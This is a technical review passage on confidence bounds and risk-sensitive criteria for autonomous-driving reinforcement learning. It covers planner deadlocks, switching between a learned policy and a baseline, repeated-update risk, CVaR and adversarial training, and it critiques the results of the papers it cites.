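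DCP's mean speed is a poor guide to how often it got stuck. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions and deadlocks separately for an unprotected left turn in nuPlan, another driving simulator, with 20 runs per planner. A planner that predicted the other vehicles' movements without considering what the car itself was about to do had one collision and three deadlocks, at a mean speed of 2.60 m/s. The paper's own planner, which predicts how traffic would respond to each possible trajectory, had no collisions and one deadlock, at 2.62 m/s. A difference of two deadlocks in 20 runs could easily be chance, but the planner with three deadlocks was hardly slower on average.

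Zhou and colleagues respond to the worry about deadlock by arguing that the car keeps updating its choice, so it can move as soon as the planner has enough confidence in a more efficient action. This works if the traffic changes. For example, once an oncoming car with unclear intentions has passed, the models no longer predict a collision with it, and the bound for turning rises.

Recomputing the bounds a tenth of a second later does not help if the situation is unchanged, because the traffic models stay fixed during a drive and produce the same bounds, apart from sampling noise. If the other driver is also waiting, the planner can keep choosing to brake indefinitely. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) calls this failure "paralysis" in robots. At every replan, doing nothing for one more cycle scores slightly better than committing to a path, so the robot never starts moving. The possible causes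 it lists include overly conservative collision margins and a controller that replans every cycle without a rule for sticking to a decision.

Two cautious cars can block each other. *STCLocker* (2025), which presents a method for finding deadlocks in simulated traffic, describes an intersection where one car is turning right and another is going straight. Roach, a learned driving policy, controls both, and each hesitates because of the other, so neither gets through. In the left-turn test, the vehicles around DCP all followed the simulator's built-in driving model, so the test does not show what happens when several DCP cars meet.

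It is also unclear whether more data would prevent stalling. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, studied the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner judges every path forward unsafe and the robot stops although a path usually exists. He argues that the planner fails because it leaves out cooperation, the way people make room for one another, and that uncertainty about each person's movements matters little. In 488 runs in a busy university dining hall, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative one.

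This objection applies only partly to DCP, because its traffic models can learn from recordings that oncoming drivers slow down for a turning car. But in a long-tail case there are few or no such recordings, and a planner that brakes will not add any.

Human drivers often resolve a standoff by inching forward and watching whether the other driver yields. Mustafa and colleagues designed their planner to do the same, and in their merging tests it identified the other driver's intention sooner than predictions made without considering the car's own plan. DCP's bound gives a manoeuvre no credit for what it might reveal about the other driver. Each simulated car follows its curve regardless of how the other driver responds, so a slow approach gets only its driving reward, and its bound still includes the collisions that stopping later would have prevented.

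A separate monitor could at least detect the problem. *CoSafe* (2026), a safety check that runs while automated cars are driving, treats standing still as a possible hazard. It uses conflicts between intended paths to work out which vehicles a stalled car is waiting for. It flags a deadlock when the waiting forms a closed loop, such as two cars that each wait for the other, and it also flags a car that has stalled without waiting for anyone. Zhou and colleagues describe no such check for DCP, and a car that brakes because its traffic models disagree could trigger either warning.

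## Switching between a learned policy and a baseline as data accumulate

DCP brakes when its traffic models disagree, which is how it can get stuck. Most developers already have a rule-based planner that can finish an ordinary turn, so a car that doubts its learned policy has a better fallback than standing still. Under the switching rule, the learned policy $\pi_l$ drives from state $s$ only if the data $D$ show with enough confidence that it would do at least as well as the baseline policy $\pi_b$:

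$$P\left(V_{\pi_l}(s) \ge V_{\pi_b}(s) \,\middle|\, D\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The baseline drives wherever the learned policy does not meet the safety criterion, which at first is nearly everywhere. As data accumulate, the learned policy takes over more situations, and the baseline keeps those with too few recordings. In the left-turn example, waiting was in effect the baseline, and turning immediately replaced it after enough clean turns had been recorded.

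### From a roundabout to the Winter Olympics

Cao and colleagues proposed a version of this rule in 2021, called confidence-aware reinforcement learning (CARL). Their learned policy intervenes only when the rule-based baseline seems to have difficulty with a situation and confidence in the learned policy is high. The first condition prevents the learned policy from intervening where the baseline already works and there is little to gain. Their stated aim was to get reliable improvement from a policy that is not yet well trained. In simulations of a two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either policy alone.

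The group's 2023 article, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, makes a stronger claim for its method, DCARL. According to its abstract, the car matches or outperforms the default policy at any stage, as CARL was meant to do, and more training "always improves or maintains its current performance". The author statement lists the two as separate techniques and links the worst confidence value only to continuous improvement.

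A policy can beat the baseline after every update and still get worse from one update to the next. For example, it might complete 90 percent of turns after one update and 75 percent after the next, while the baseline completes 67 percent.

A lower bound can support the second promise in a limited sense. If the car replaces its policy only when a new one has a higher bound, each replacement raises the guaranteed value, but the true value can still fall. For example, the current policy might have a true value of 9 and a bound of 5.5, because it has few recorded drives, while a new policy has a true value of 8 and a bound of 7. Switching raises the guarantee by 1.5 points and loses one point per drive. The word "always" therefore suits the guaranteed value better than the performance itself. (Even the guarantee can drop between replacements, if a new recording of the current policy ends in a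 collision.)

According to the abstract, the team evaluated DCARL in simulations and on an experimental vehicle and found that it improved continuously "in various cases". The car learned from data it collected while driving, without a lengthy pre-training phase. The team also demonstrated the technology on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. In Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety* (March 2023), Cao says that performance kept improving as mileage and data grew. Yang, the team leader, says that large-scale verification on open roads was still to come.

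Neither the abstract nor the news report gives a mileage or a collision rate. The Olympic demonstration is evidence that the method can run on a real car. Testing whether performance ever falls would require measuring it after every update, with enough drives each time to detect a small decline.

### Ten networks and a vote

The T-junction study by Zhou and colleagues describes a switch of this kind in full. They call it uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL). Ten times a second, the planner goes through these steps:

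1. The baseline proposes an action. It draws seven candidate curves, predicts the other vehicles with a simple model such as constant speed in a straight line, and discards the curves that would lead to a collision. It then takes the cheapest remaining curve, or brakes if none remains.
2. Ten neural networks estimate the value of every action. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random share of the data, about 80 percent of the recorded steps.
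3. For each action, the planner counts the networks that value it above the baseline's action. The action with the most votes becomes the learned policy's proposal, $a_l$.
4. The proposal replaces the baseline's action, $a_b$, if it passes three tests. Its average value across the networks must be at least as high, its share of the votes must exceed a threshold, and both actions must have had a minimum number of training updates in similar states.

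The share of votes stands in for the probability in the switching rule:

$$P_o(s) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\left[Q_n(s,a_l) > Q_n(s,a_b)\right].$$

In one recorded turn, the planner initially used the learned action because the variance of the ten values was only 0.0073. After 0.2 seconds, the learned policy proposed accelerating to more than 5 m/s towards a vehicle turning left ahead. The variance had risen to 0.028 and the networks had not been trained in similar states, so the baseline took over and braked almost to a standstill. The learned policy resumed driving 0.4 seconds later and completed the turn.

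The training target also matters for the guarantee. In place of Q-learning's maximum over the next actions, UBRL uses the value of the baseline's next action:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q\left(s_{t+1}, \pi_b(s_{t+1})\right).$$

Zhou and colleagues chose this target because it makes training more stable. It also removes the maximum that compounds overestimation, and defines each value as the return from taking an action for one step and then letting the baseline drive. By the policy improvement theorem, if the chosen action's value is at least as high as that of the baseline's action in every state, the policy that takes the chosen actions is at least as good as the baseline over the whole drive. Correct decisions every tenth of a second are therefore enough to guarantee this, without evaluating the mixture of the two policies directly.

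The drawback is that an action's learned value doesn't account for what the learned policy would do next. Pulling into a tight gap may be a good idea only if the car keeps accelerating. If the baseline would brake halfway across, the networks learn a low value for pulling in.

Three cases that Zhou and colleagues followed through training show why the planner also needs a minimum number of updates. The variance was 0.005 in a case with 431 updates, 0.013 in one with 38 and 0.017 in one with none. The last two variances are so close that a limit on variance alone would not reliably distinguish little training from none. The update count distinguishes them easily, but it depends on which states are treated as similar. Zhou and colleagues divided the range of each state variable into ten intervals, and wider intervals would have given higher counts without any new data.

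### Why each network compares both actions

An alternative to the vote is to compute separate bounds for the two policies and compare them. This loses information, because the two values share much of their uncertainty. A network that expects aggressive traffic gives low values to both actions, and one that expects gentle traffic gives high values to both. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q_l - Q_b) = \operatorname{Var}(Q_l) + \operatorname{Var}(Q_b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Q_l, Q_b),$$

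so the more the two values rise and fall together, the more certain the comparison is. Two invented sets of values show how the methods can disagree.

| | Networks disagree about traffic | Networks disagree about the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the learned action | 0.50, 0.55, and so on up to 0.95 | 0.50 in all ten |
| Values of the baseline's action | 0.05 lower in every network | 0.90 in nine, 0.40 in one |
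| Votes for the learned action | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lowest learned value against highest baseline value | 0.50 against 0.90: baseline drives | 0.50 against 0.90: baseline drives |
| Lowest learned value against lowest baseline value | 0.50 against 0.45: learned policy drives | 0.50 against 0.40: learned policy drives |

In the first case, every network gives the learned action a higher value than the baseline's, but comparing the learned action's lowest value with the baseline's highest would still select the baseline. In the second, comparing the two lowest values selects the learned policy, although nine of the ten networks value it far below the baseline. DCP's rule of picking the highest bound would make the same choice. That choice protects the car if the tenth network is right, but it does not mean the learned policy is likely to beat the baseline.

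The vote share doesn't reflect the size of the differences. If nine networks value the learned action 0.02 above the baseline action and the tenth values it 0.5 below, the learned action wins 90 percent of the votes but is worse on average. UBRL's requirement on the average value rules out the learned action in this case.

Ten votes also give limited confidence. By the symmetry argument for ensembles, requiring all ten votes would still wrongly switch to the learned policy in up to 1 case in 11, even if the true difference were another draw from the distribution behind the networks. Choosing the action with the most votes weakens the test further. The planner has eight actions including braking, so there are seven alternatives to the baseline's choice. If all seven were exactly as good as the baseline's action and every vote were an independent coin toss, at least one would get seven or more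 votes 73 percent of the time. Votes on similar curves are not independent, which reduces the problem, but the winner's curse applies to votes as well as to values.

### What the 94.8 percent counts

UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 percent over about 300,000 training steps. According to Zhou and colleagues, UBRL outperformed the baseline at every stage, including the first 120,000 steps or so, when the learned policy alone did worse. (They equate 300,000 frames with roughly 30,000 training episodes. That would be one second of driving per episode at the planner's rate, so the number of turns behind these figures is uncertain.)

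With 1,000 attempts per test, the overall improvement is far too large to be chance. The claim about every stage is harder to check, because at a success rate near 67 percent, the difference between two tests has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small shortfall could go unnoticed. The formal aim is also stricter than the test, since it requires UBRL to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, while the test averages over random traffic.

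Like the reward, the success rate treats a collision and a stall alike. A car counts as stuck after standing still for five seconds, so one that waits six seconds for a gap fails just as one that crashes does. Failures fell from 328 to 52 per 1,000, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many were collisions. Most of the 328 may have been stalls and most of the 52 collisions.

The switch would allow such a change. If the baseline completed 67.2 percent of turns and stalled in the rest, while the learned policy completed 94.8 percent and crashed in the rest, every well-trained network would rate the learned policy higher. Under a reward of 10 for a clean turn, 0 for a stall and −500 for a collision, the baseline would be worth 6.7 and the learned policy −16.5. More data would not correct the choice, because it would only improve the networks' estimates of the wrong quantity.

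Zhou and colleagues also varied the two thresholds. After 300,000 steps, the vote threshold made little difference below 0.4. Above that, raising it reduced the use of the learned policy and lowered the success rate. At a threshold of 1, UBRL always uses the baseline because no vote can exceed 1. The learned policy was already good by that stage of training, so a strict vote could do little except limit its use. It would have been better to test the value of a strict vote before 120,000 steps, when the learned policy was still worse than the baseline.

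The paper does vary the minimum update count at different stages of training. A moderate minimum improved performance, while one above about 80 could reduce it. The parameter table lists neither threshold, so the confidence level behind the 94.8 percent is unknown.

### A probability about single drives

A different switch appears in work from Tianjin University. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, use a baseline that has itself learned from human interventions. A second policy starts as a copy of it and then trains to maximise reward. A network predicts a bell curve of returns for each policy's action, with averages $Q_r$ and $Q_g$ and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, where $r$ marks the reward-trained policy and $g$ the human-guided one. The reward-trained policy drives only if

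$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q_r - Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right) > 1-\delta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This differs from the switching rule, despite resembling it, because the standard deviations describe how much returns vary from drive to drive, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The left side is the probability that one random drive by the new policy beats one random drive by the old, assuming that the two are independent. If the new policy is certain to be 4 points better on average and both standard deviations are 20, that probability is only 56 percent, and more data will not raise it. In unfamiliar situations, the probability could instead be too high, because the network may extrapolate a narrow curve from too little data.

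Li and colleagues also derive a guarantee relative to the human-guided policy. Writing $J$ for the expected return and $\pi^m$ for the mixture of the two policies, it is

$$J(\pi^m) \ge J(\pi^g) - (1-\beta)\,\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\max}\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a weighted share of the time that the human-guided policy drives, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation. For any $\delta$ below 0.5, $\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ is negative, so the formula implies an improvement that grows as returns get noisier, which cannot be right. The proof takes the condition under which the human-guided policy drives and applies it to the steps when the other policy drives. It also treats the network's averages as exact, so even with the sign corrected, it would not cover errors from limited data.

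The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In MetaDrive, a simulator with randomly generated roads, 50,000 steps of learning with human interventions gave a success rate of 83 percent and 0.31 crashes per test episode. After another 950,000 steps with the switch, success reached 91 percent and crashes fell to 0.16. The human drivers succeeded in 97 percent of episodes but crashed more often, at 0.39 per episode, and had a slightly lower average return.

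Training with the switch still caused about 140 collisions, or roughly seven per 50,000 steps, compared with 36 during the human-guided stage. Standard reinforcement learning methods had thousands of collisions over a million steps. The switch made exploration much safer, but not safe enough for public roads. Li and colleagues also report road tests in complex traffic.

### Testing each update against the last

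*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* objects that switching to a baseline, as CARL does, cannot ensure that each update improves on the one before. Its planner, HCPI-RL, adapts high-confidence policy improvement by making the current learned policy the standard that a candidate has to beat. A candidate $\pi_{\text{can}}$ replaces the current policy $\pi_{\text{cur}}$ only if

$$\rho_-(\pi_{\text{can}}) > \hat\rho(\pi_{\text{cur}}),$$

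where $\rho_-$ is a lower confidence bound on the average return and $\hat\rho$ is an ordinary estimate. A rule-based planner remains as a second safeguard and drives whenever the learned policy's return is lower than its own.

In each round, the current policy completes 39 simulated drives. The planner adds 13 of them to the training set and 26 to the test set. It trains a candidate policy on the training set, then uses importance sampling and a bootstrap to compute the candidate's bound from the test set. If the candidate passes, the planner adopts it and empties both datasets. If it fails, the planner adds 39 more drives, trains further and tests the next candidate on the enlarged test set.

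The paper compares confidence levels of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in two emergencies: a truck cutting in from the next lane 15 metres ahead, and a vehicle braking hard 10 metres ahead. At higher levels, the planner adopted fewer new policies, and its performance improved later but more steadily. A stricter test lowers the risk that performance drops, but the planner needs more drives to find a candidate that passes it.

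The stated level is not the true error rate, which may be higher or lower. After a rejection, testing the next candidate on many of the same drives brings back the multiple-testing problem and can push the error rate well above the stated level.

The test is also stricter than it needs to be for small changes, because it does not compare the two policies drive by drive. For 26 drives whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.075 at 90 percent confidence, and a candidate has to appear better by at least that much. If the candidate differs so little that reweighting typically changes each return by 0.1, a bound on the average difference would have a margin of only 0.025, so a paired test could detect improvements a third as large.

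HCPI-RL had no collisions in 100 test episodes each of the cut-in and braking emergencies. Going by the reported differences, the rule-based planner succeeded in 27 percent of the cut-in episodes and none of the braking episodes. A guarantee to do at least as well as this baseline would therefore not ensure any success in the braking case.

In the test on a congested motorway, HCPI-RL's success rate was 10 percentage points above the rule-based planner's, but that of a planner trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, was 11 points below it. According to the description of the set-up, the PPO planner also had the rule-based fallback, with a switch taken from the Tsinghua group's earlier papers. If the success rate is for that combination, the switch failed to keep performance at the level of the baseline, and other switching rules could fail in the same way. With 100 episodes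 per planner, chance could account for part of the gap.

A newer method searches directly for policies with a high bound. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies it to flex-route buses, which can leave their fixed route to serve passengers. Computing a tight bound for every candidate is slow, and the usual cap on importance weights leaves parts of the calculation without a usable gradient. The method instead computes bounds for many slightly altered versions of the current policy, trains a neural network to predict the bound from the policy's parameters, and uses the network's gradient to adjust those parameters to increase the predicted bound. Because the search selects for high predictions, it may end at a policy whose bound the network overestimates. A separate test on fresh data would be needed to restore the guarantee.

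### Fifty updates at 95 percent confidence

A car that keeps learning has to pass such a test again and again. If each update has an independent 5 percent chance of being a step back, the chance of at least one step back in 50 updates is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The expected number is 2.5. The table shows the same calculation for other confidence levels, including those in the HCPI-RL experiment.

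| Confidence in each update | At least one step back in 10 updates | At least one step back in 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | almost certain |
| 80% | 89% | almost certain |
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% |

These figures assume that every update uses its full tolerance. A valid test passes a worse policy at most 5 percent of the time, and a much worse one far less often. If most candidates are real improvements, harmful updates will be rarer than in the table. They become more likely as the policy nears its best possible performance, because fewer candidates can improve on it. Most will reduce average performance only slightly, but they may reduce it a lot in a rare situation.

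To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 50 updates, engineers can allow each update a tolerance of 0.1 percent. Under the normal approximation, each test then requires about 3.5 times as many drives as a test at 5 percent to get the same margin. When the recorded drives contain no collisions, using the exact limit on collision risk requires 2.3 times as many.

A car that learns indefinitely has no final number of updates to divide by. The tolerance can instead shrink with each update $k$:

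$$\delta_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{k^2}.$$

These tolerances add up to 5 percent no matter how long the car keeps learning. The tolerance is 3 percent for the first update, 0.03 percent for the tenth and 0.001 percent for the fiftieth, so later improvements need more and more evidence. "Always improves", taken literally, would require a tolerance of zero, which no finite number of drives can meet.

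If each new policy only has to beat its predecessor, mistakes can let through several slightly worse policies in a row, and performance can fall below the original baseline without any single test detecting it. A separate test against that baseline can detect the decline and limit the damage.

### Learning from disengagements

Updating a policy less often also leaves fewer chances to make it worse. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the Tsinghua group with the ride-hailing company Didi, selects which events should change the policy. It starts from disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the automated system. It analyses 2,843 of them from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilds representative cases in CARLA.

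The method looks for other road users whose behaviour the policy had rarely met in training. A model trained on the policy's past drives generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the observed position has a probability below 0.01 percent under these predictions, the method marks that moment as the start of the reason for the disengagement. If it finds no such moment, it treats the takeover as casual and does not change the policy. In a test on 2,400 frames of normal driving, it correctly found no reason in 92.5 percent of frames, or 99.7 percent when it considered only road users within 20 metres.

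When there is a reason, the policy trains in simulated variations of the event. Some movements stay as recorded, and driving models with random noise generate others, so the policy does not just memorise one recording. Training used no more than 5 percent of the cases of each type. The table gives the results for two types of event, where stalls are drives that neither collided nor passed.

| Training method | Person rushing across: collisions | Passed | Stalled | Sudden cut-in: collisions | Passed | Stalled |
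|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded events | 45% | 55% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Variations from a randomly chosen moment | 12% | 49% | 39% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 18% | 6% | 81% | 13% |

When a person rushed across, the policy trained from random moments collided about a quarter as often as the one trained on replays. UBRL's reward would still rank the policy trained from random moments lower because it completed fewer drives, so reporting collisions and stalls separately makes a difference here.

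DRARL does not use a confidence bound to decide which policy drives. Zhou and colleagues set such methods aside because they depend on the learned policy's internal workings, and the team wanted a method that makes no assumptions about the policy, although theirs still needs the policy's training history. The procedure therefore does not check, with a stated confidence, that the updated policy beats the old one before it drives. The tests include milder versions of each event to see whether the new policy had become too cautious, but they do not measure whether it got worse at ordinary turns. A paired lower bound could add the missing confidence check, but if the test drives came from the same simulated reconstructions, the bound would hold only for traffic that behaves as it does there.

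## How the criterion differs from other cautious criteria

A lower confidence bound protects a car against uncertainty about the average return, but not against an unlucky outcome when the average is well known. In the left-turn example, a clean turn returns 10 and a collision returns −500. Suppose a million recorded immediate turns include 1,000 collisions. Turning immediately is then worth 9.49 on average, with a lower bound of about 9.46, so it still ranks above waiting, which is worth 6.

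Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, leads to the opposite choice. In the worst 1 percent of these turns, one in ten ends in a collision, so the CVaR is $0.1 \times (-500) + 0.9 \times 10 = -41$. If waiting never leads to a collision, it still scores 6, so the car waits.

CVaR has the opposite weakness. If the data consist of 20 clean turns, every recorded return is 10, so CVaR is 10 whatever tail fraction is used. The car would therefore turn, although the lower bound for the same data is −60.9.

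Other cautious methods define the worst case in other ways:

| Criterion | What the worst case ranges over | What it needs | Effect of more recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | Average returns that fit the data | Recorded drives | The bound approaches the true average |
| CVaR | Outcomes of single drives | Enough drives to include the bad outcomes | A more accurate estimate, but no less caution |
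| Training against an adversary | Disturbances up to a limit that engineers set | A simulator | None, unless engineers change the limit |
| Planning for every possible movement | Everything other road users could physically do | Limits on acceleration and steering, and accurate sensors | None |
| Pessimistic offline training | Action values that fit the data, at each step | A fixed set of recorded drives | Smaller penalties |

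### Training for the worst outcomes

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) was an early application of CVaR to driving. A critic network predicts the mean and variance of the return for each action, and an actor network learns to choose accelerations with a higher CVaR. Both networks receive $\alpha$ as an input, and each training episode uses a random value of it, so engineers can make the finished policy more or less cautious without retraining.

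The critic treats returns as a bell curve. For a mean $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the CVaR is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q - \frac{\phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. A bell curve is a poor description of rare collisions, as the turns with a collision risk of one in 1,000 show:

| Worst fraction | True CVaR | CVaR from a bell curve with the same mean and variance |
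|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | −18.8 |
| 1% | −41 | −33.5 |
| 0.1% | −500 | −44.8 |

Tang and colleagues argue that the curve's thin tails are not very restrictive, because no return can be much worse than the collision penalty. But in this example, the curve overstates the danger at 10 percent and leaves out most of it at 0.1 percent.

The paper also gives the wrong factor in front of $\sigma$. It prints $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which is 0.79 at $\alpha = 0.02$, but the correct factor is 2.42. A factor of 0.79 corresponds to roughly the worst half of outcomes, so if the code followed the printed formula, the policy was much less cautious than the label $\alpha = 0.02$ implies. Another problem is that the paper's main theorem assumes the same action in the same state always has the same result. Under that assumption, returns do not vary and CVaR equals the ordinary average, so the case for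 the method depends on its experiments.

Those experiments simulated a left turn and a motorway merge, where other drivers might yield, ignore the car or speed up. After training, Tang and colleagues made the traffic denser, up to 15 metres per second faster, or both. The table gives the range of results over six such changes, with 100 drives for each. DDPG is a standard method that maximises the average return.

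| Policy | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: completed | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.02$ | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0–3% | 97–100% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 1$ | 15–26% | 74–85% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 80–94% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

On the left turn, the cautious policies were safer than DDPG and completed more turns. In the merge, the most cautious policy avoided collisions mainly by not merging. The rewards help explain this, since an unfinished drive scores 0 and a collision −50. If a completed merge earns 10, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is above 0 only when the collision risk is below $\alpha/6$. At $\alpha = 0.02$, not merging is the better choice once the risk exceeds 0.33 percent. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the threshold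 is 10 percent.

Tang and colleagues first tried to get safer policies by increasing the collision penalty, for example to −1,000, but the car often did not attempt the manoeuvre. CVaR can have a similar effect to a heavier penalty. If all clean turns have the same return and collisions are rarer than 1 in 100, CVaR over the worst 1 percent gives each collision's loss 100 times the weight it has in the average. In the left-turn example, turning at once is better on average if the collision risk is below about 1 in 128, but with this CVaR the risk has to be below 1 in 12,750.

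The policy with $\alpha = 1$ should maximise the plain average, as DDPG does. Yet even in the traffic used for training, it collided in 15 percent of left turns, while DDPG had no collisions in them. Something other than caution must therefore cause some of the difference between the CVaR policies, perhaps the use of one network for every level of risk. This makes DDPG a fairer comparison than the policy with $\alpha = 1$.

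CVaR does not measure a lack of data, so the good left-turn results in unfamiliar traffic need another explanation. The cautious policies took longer to finish, for instance because they waited for wider gaps, which also leave room for a faster car. This caution helps when the unfamiliar danger resembles a familiar one. It may also explain the policies' results in CARLA, where Tang and colleagues tested them without retraining. The collision rate on the left turn was 0 percent at $\alpha = 0.2$, 24 percent at 0.5 and 42 percent at 1.

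Engineers who want protection from both ignorance and bad luck can put a lower bound on the CVaR by computing it under the least favourable traffic model that fits the data. This takes far more evidence than bounding the average return. If waiting is known to be worth 6, a planner with a 95 percent bound on the average return needs 381 clean immediate turns before it chooses turning over waiting. With a 95 percent bound on the CVaR over the worst 1 percent, it needs about 38,200.

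### An adversary, or every possible movement

In adversarial training, a second network learns to make the car fail. It might control how hard an oncoming driver accelerates, or add errors to the car's sensor readings. The driving policy $\pi$ and the adversary $\nu$ train against each other in a simulator, towards the solution of

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

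where $\mathcal{N}$ contains the disturbances that engineers allow.

How cautious the policy becomes depends on that limit. Suppose a left turn takes 3.5 seconds and the oncoming car is travelling at 10 metres per second. At constant speed, the car covers 35 metres during the turn. If the adversary can add 1 m/s² of acceleration, it covers 41.1 metres, so the policy has to learn to wait for a larger gap. If hardly any real drivers accelerate at such a junction, the extra waiting gains almost nothing. If some accelerate at 3 m/s², the training does not prepare the policy for them. Even a large number of recordings of the junction would not change the policy unless engineers used them to adjust the limit.

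In the ensemble method of Zhou and colleagues, the worst traffic model is learned from recordings, so it becomes milder as evidence of safe turns accumulates. Adversarial training, by contrast, can include behaviour nobody has recorded. However, the adversary is an imperfectly trained neural network, so its failure to cause a collision does not prove that no allowed disturbance would. Tang and colleagues also warn that maximising the worst case directly can produce overly pessimistic policies.

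A planner does not need a learned adversary if it allows for every physically possible movement. It calculates all the positions another vehicle could reach at each future moment, then looks for a path that avoids them. With a limit of 4 m/s² on acceleration and braking, which Tang and colleagues set for their simulated vehicles, the oncoming car could cover 59.5 metres during the turn. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the set of possible positions is 4 metres long after one second, 16 metres after two and 35.5 metres after three, before the length of the vehicle is added.

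This method offers a stronger guarantee than a confidence level does. If the physical limits are right, the sensors detect every road user and the car always has a safe path to a standstill, it will not drive into anyone, however rare their behaviour. It needs no recordings of how people drive. But it gives a driver who accelerates fully towards a turning car as much weight as one who holds a steady speed, however much data is available. The always-conservative planner in Zhou and colleagues' left-turn test worked on this principle, which explains its low speed.

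### Pessimism during training

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without any new driving. Since the policy cannot try an unfamiliar action and discover that it is bad, overestimated values are a particular danger. Pessimistic methods lower the values of poorly recorded actions during training. A simple version changes the Q-learning target to

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\right],$$

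where the penalty $b$ is larger for actions with less data.

DCP, the left-turn planner of Zhou and colleagues, uses its lower bound to rank ten existing manoeuvres. Pessimistic training uses a similar idea to create the policy, so it can find behaviour outside a preset list of candidates. But its penalties add up along a drive, which can make it more cautious than a single bound on the whole return. Suppose one traffic model predicts a return of 5 for the first half of a turn and 1 for the second, while another predicts 1 and then 5. Both predict a total of 6, so the lowest total is 6. Taking the lower value for each half separately gives a total of 2, which neither model predicts.

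The final value is also not guaranteed to be a valid bound. Training searches for policies with high penalised values, so if the penalties are too small, it again favours policies whose values are overestimated (the winner's curse).

Li and colleagues trained a policy on 50,000 steps of human driving using conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method. The policy succeeded in 9 percent of episodes, compared with 97 percent for the human drivers, and averaged 1.45 crashes per episode. This may be because a small error can take the car into a situation where no action has a good record, and pessimism then gives little guidance. The dataset may also have been too small, since two methods that imitated the same drivers never reached the destination.

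### What C-HAC's 85 percent refers to

C-HAC, Li and colleagues' method for switching between a human-guided policy and a reward-trained one, compares the returns of single drives, so its confidence reflects aleatoric uncertainty. At $\delta = 0.15$, the value used in the experiments, the reward-trained policy drives only if its probability of a higher return exceeds 85 percent. In terms of the averages $Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, this means

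$$Q_r - Q_g > 1.04\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}.$$

If both standard deviations are 20, the reward-trained policy has to be at least 29.3 points better on average.

Li and colleagues treat the standard deviations as uncertainty in the estimated returns. This interpretation also affects when the second training stage starts. In that stage, the reward-trained policy begins to share control, but only after the average standard deviation falls below a threshold, which they take as a sign of confidence. In unpredictable traffic, an accurate network's average standard deviation would never fall below a threshold set lower than the real variation in returns. A poorly trained network's average might fall below the threshold too early.

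The ablation experiment, which removes parts of the method one at a time, shows that the switch is still useful. The table lists how much test reward fell during the second stage.

| Version | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Full method, $\delta = 0.15$ | 20% |
| Comparison of averages only, equivalent to $\delta = 0.5$ | 50% |
| No shared control | 70% |

The two policies start out identical, so at $\delta = 0.5$ the slightest overestimate is enough for the new policy to take over, while $\delta = 0.15$ requires a clear margin. The results support having a margin, but not necessarily one that depends on the spread of returns. A fixed margin of, say, 30 points might work as well, but the ablation didn't include one.

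The evidence for fewer collisions in training is weaker. The version that compared only averages had 200 collisions in training. The full method averaged 176 in the main results, with a standard deviation of 32 over three runs, so the difference is within the normal variation between runs.

### Treating the two uncertainties separately

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use a formula of almost the same form as C-HAC's, but with epistemic uncertainty. Their car learns to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA and can ask a rule-based expert for advice during training. Several network heads, which share their early layers, each predict a distribution of returns. There are two triggers for advice:

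- **Epistemic:** the heads disagree about the CVaR, averaged over all actions.
- **Aleatoric:** the worst returns predicted for the chosen action vary widely.

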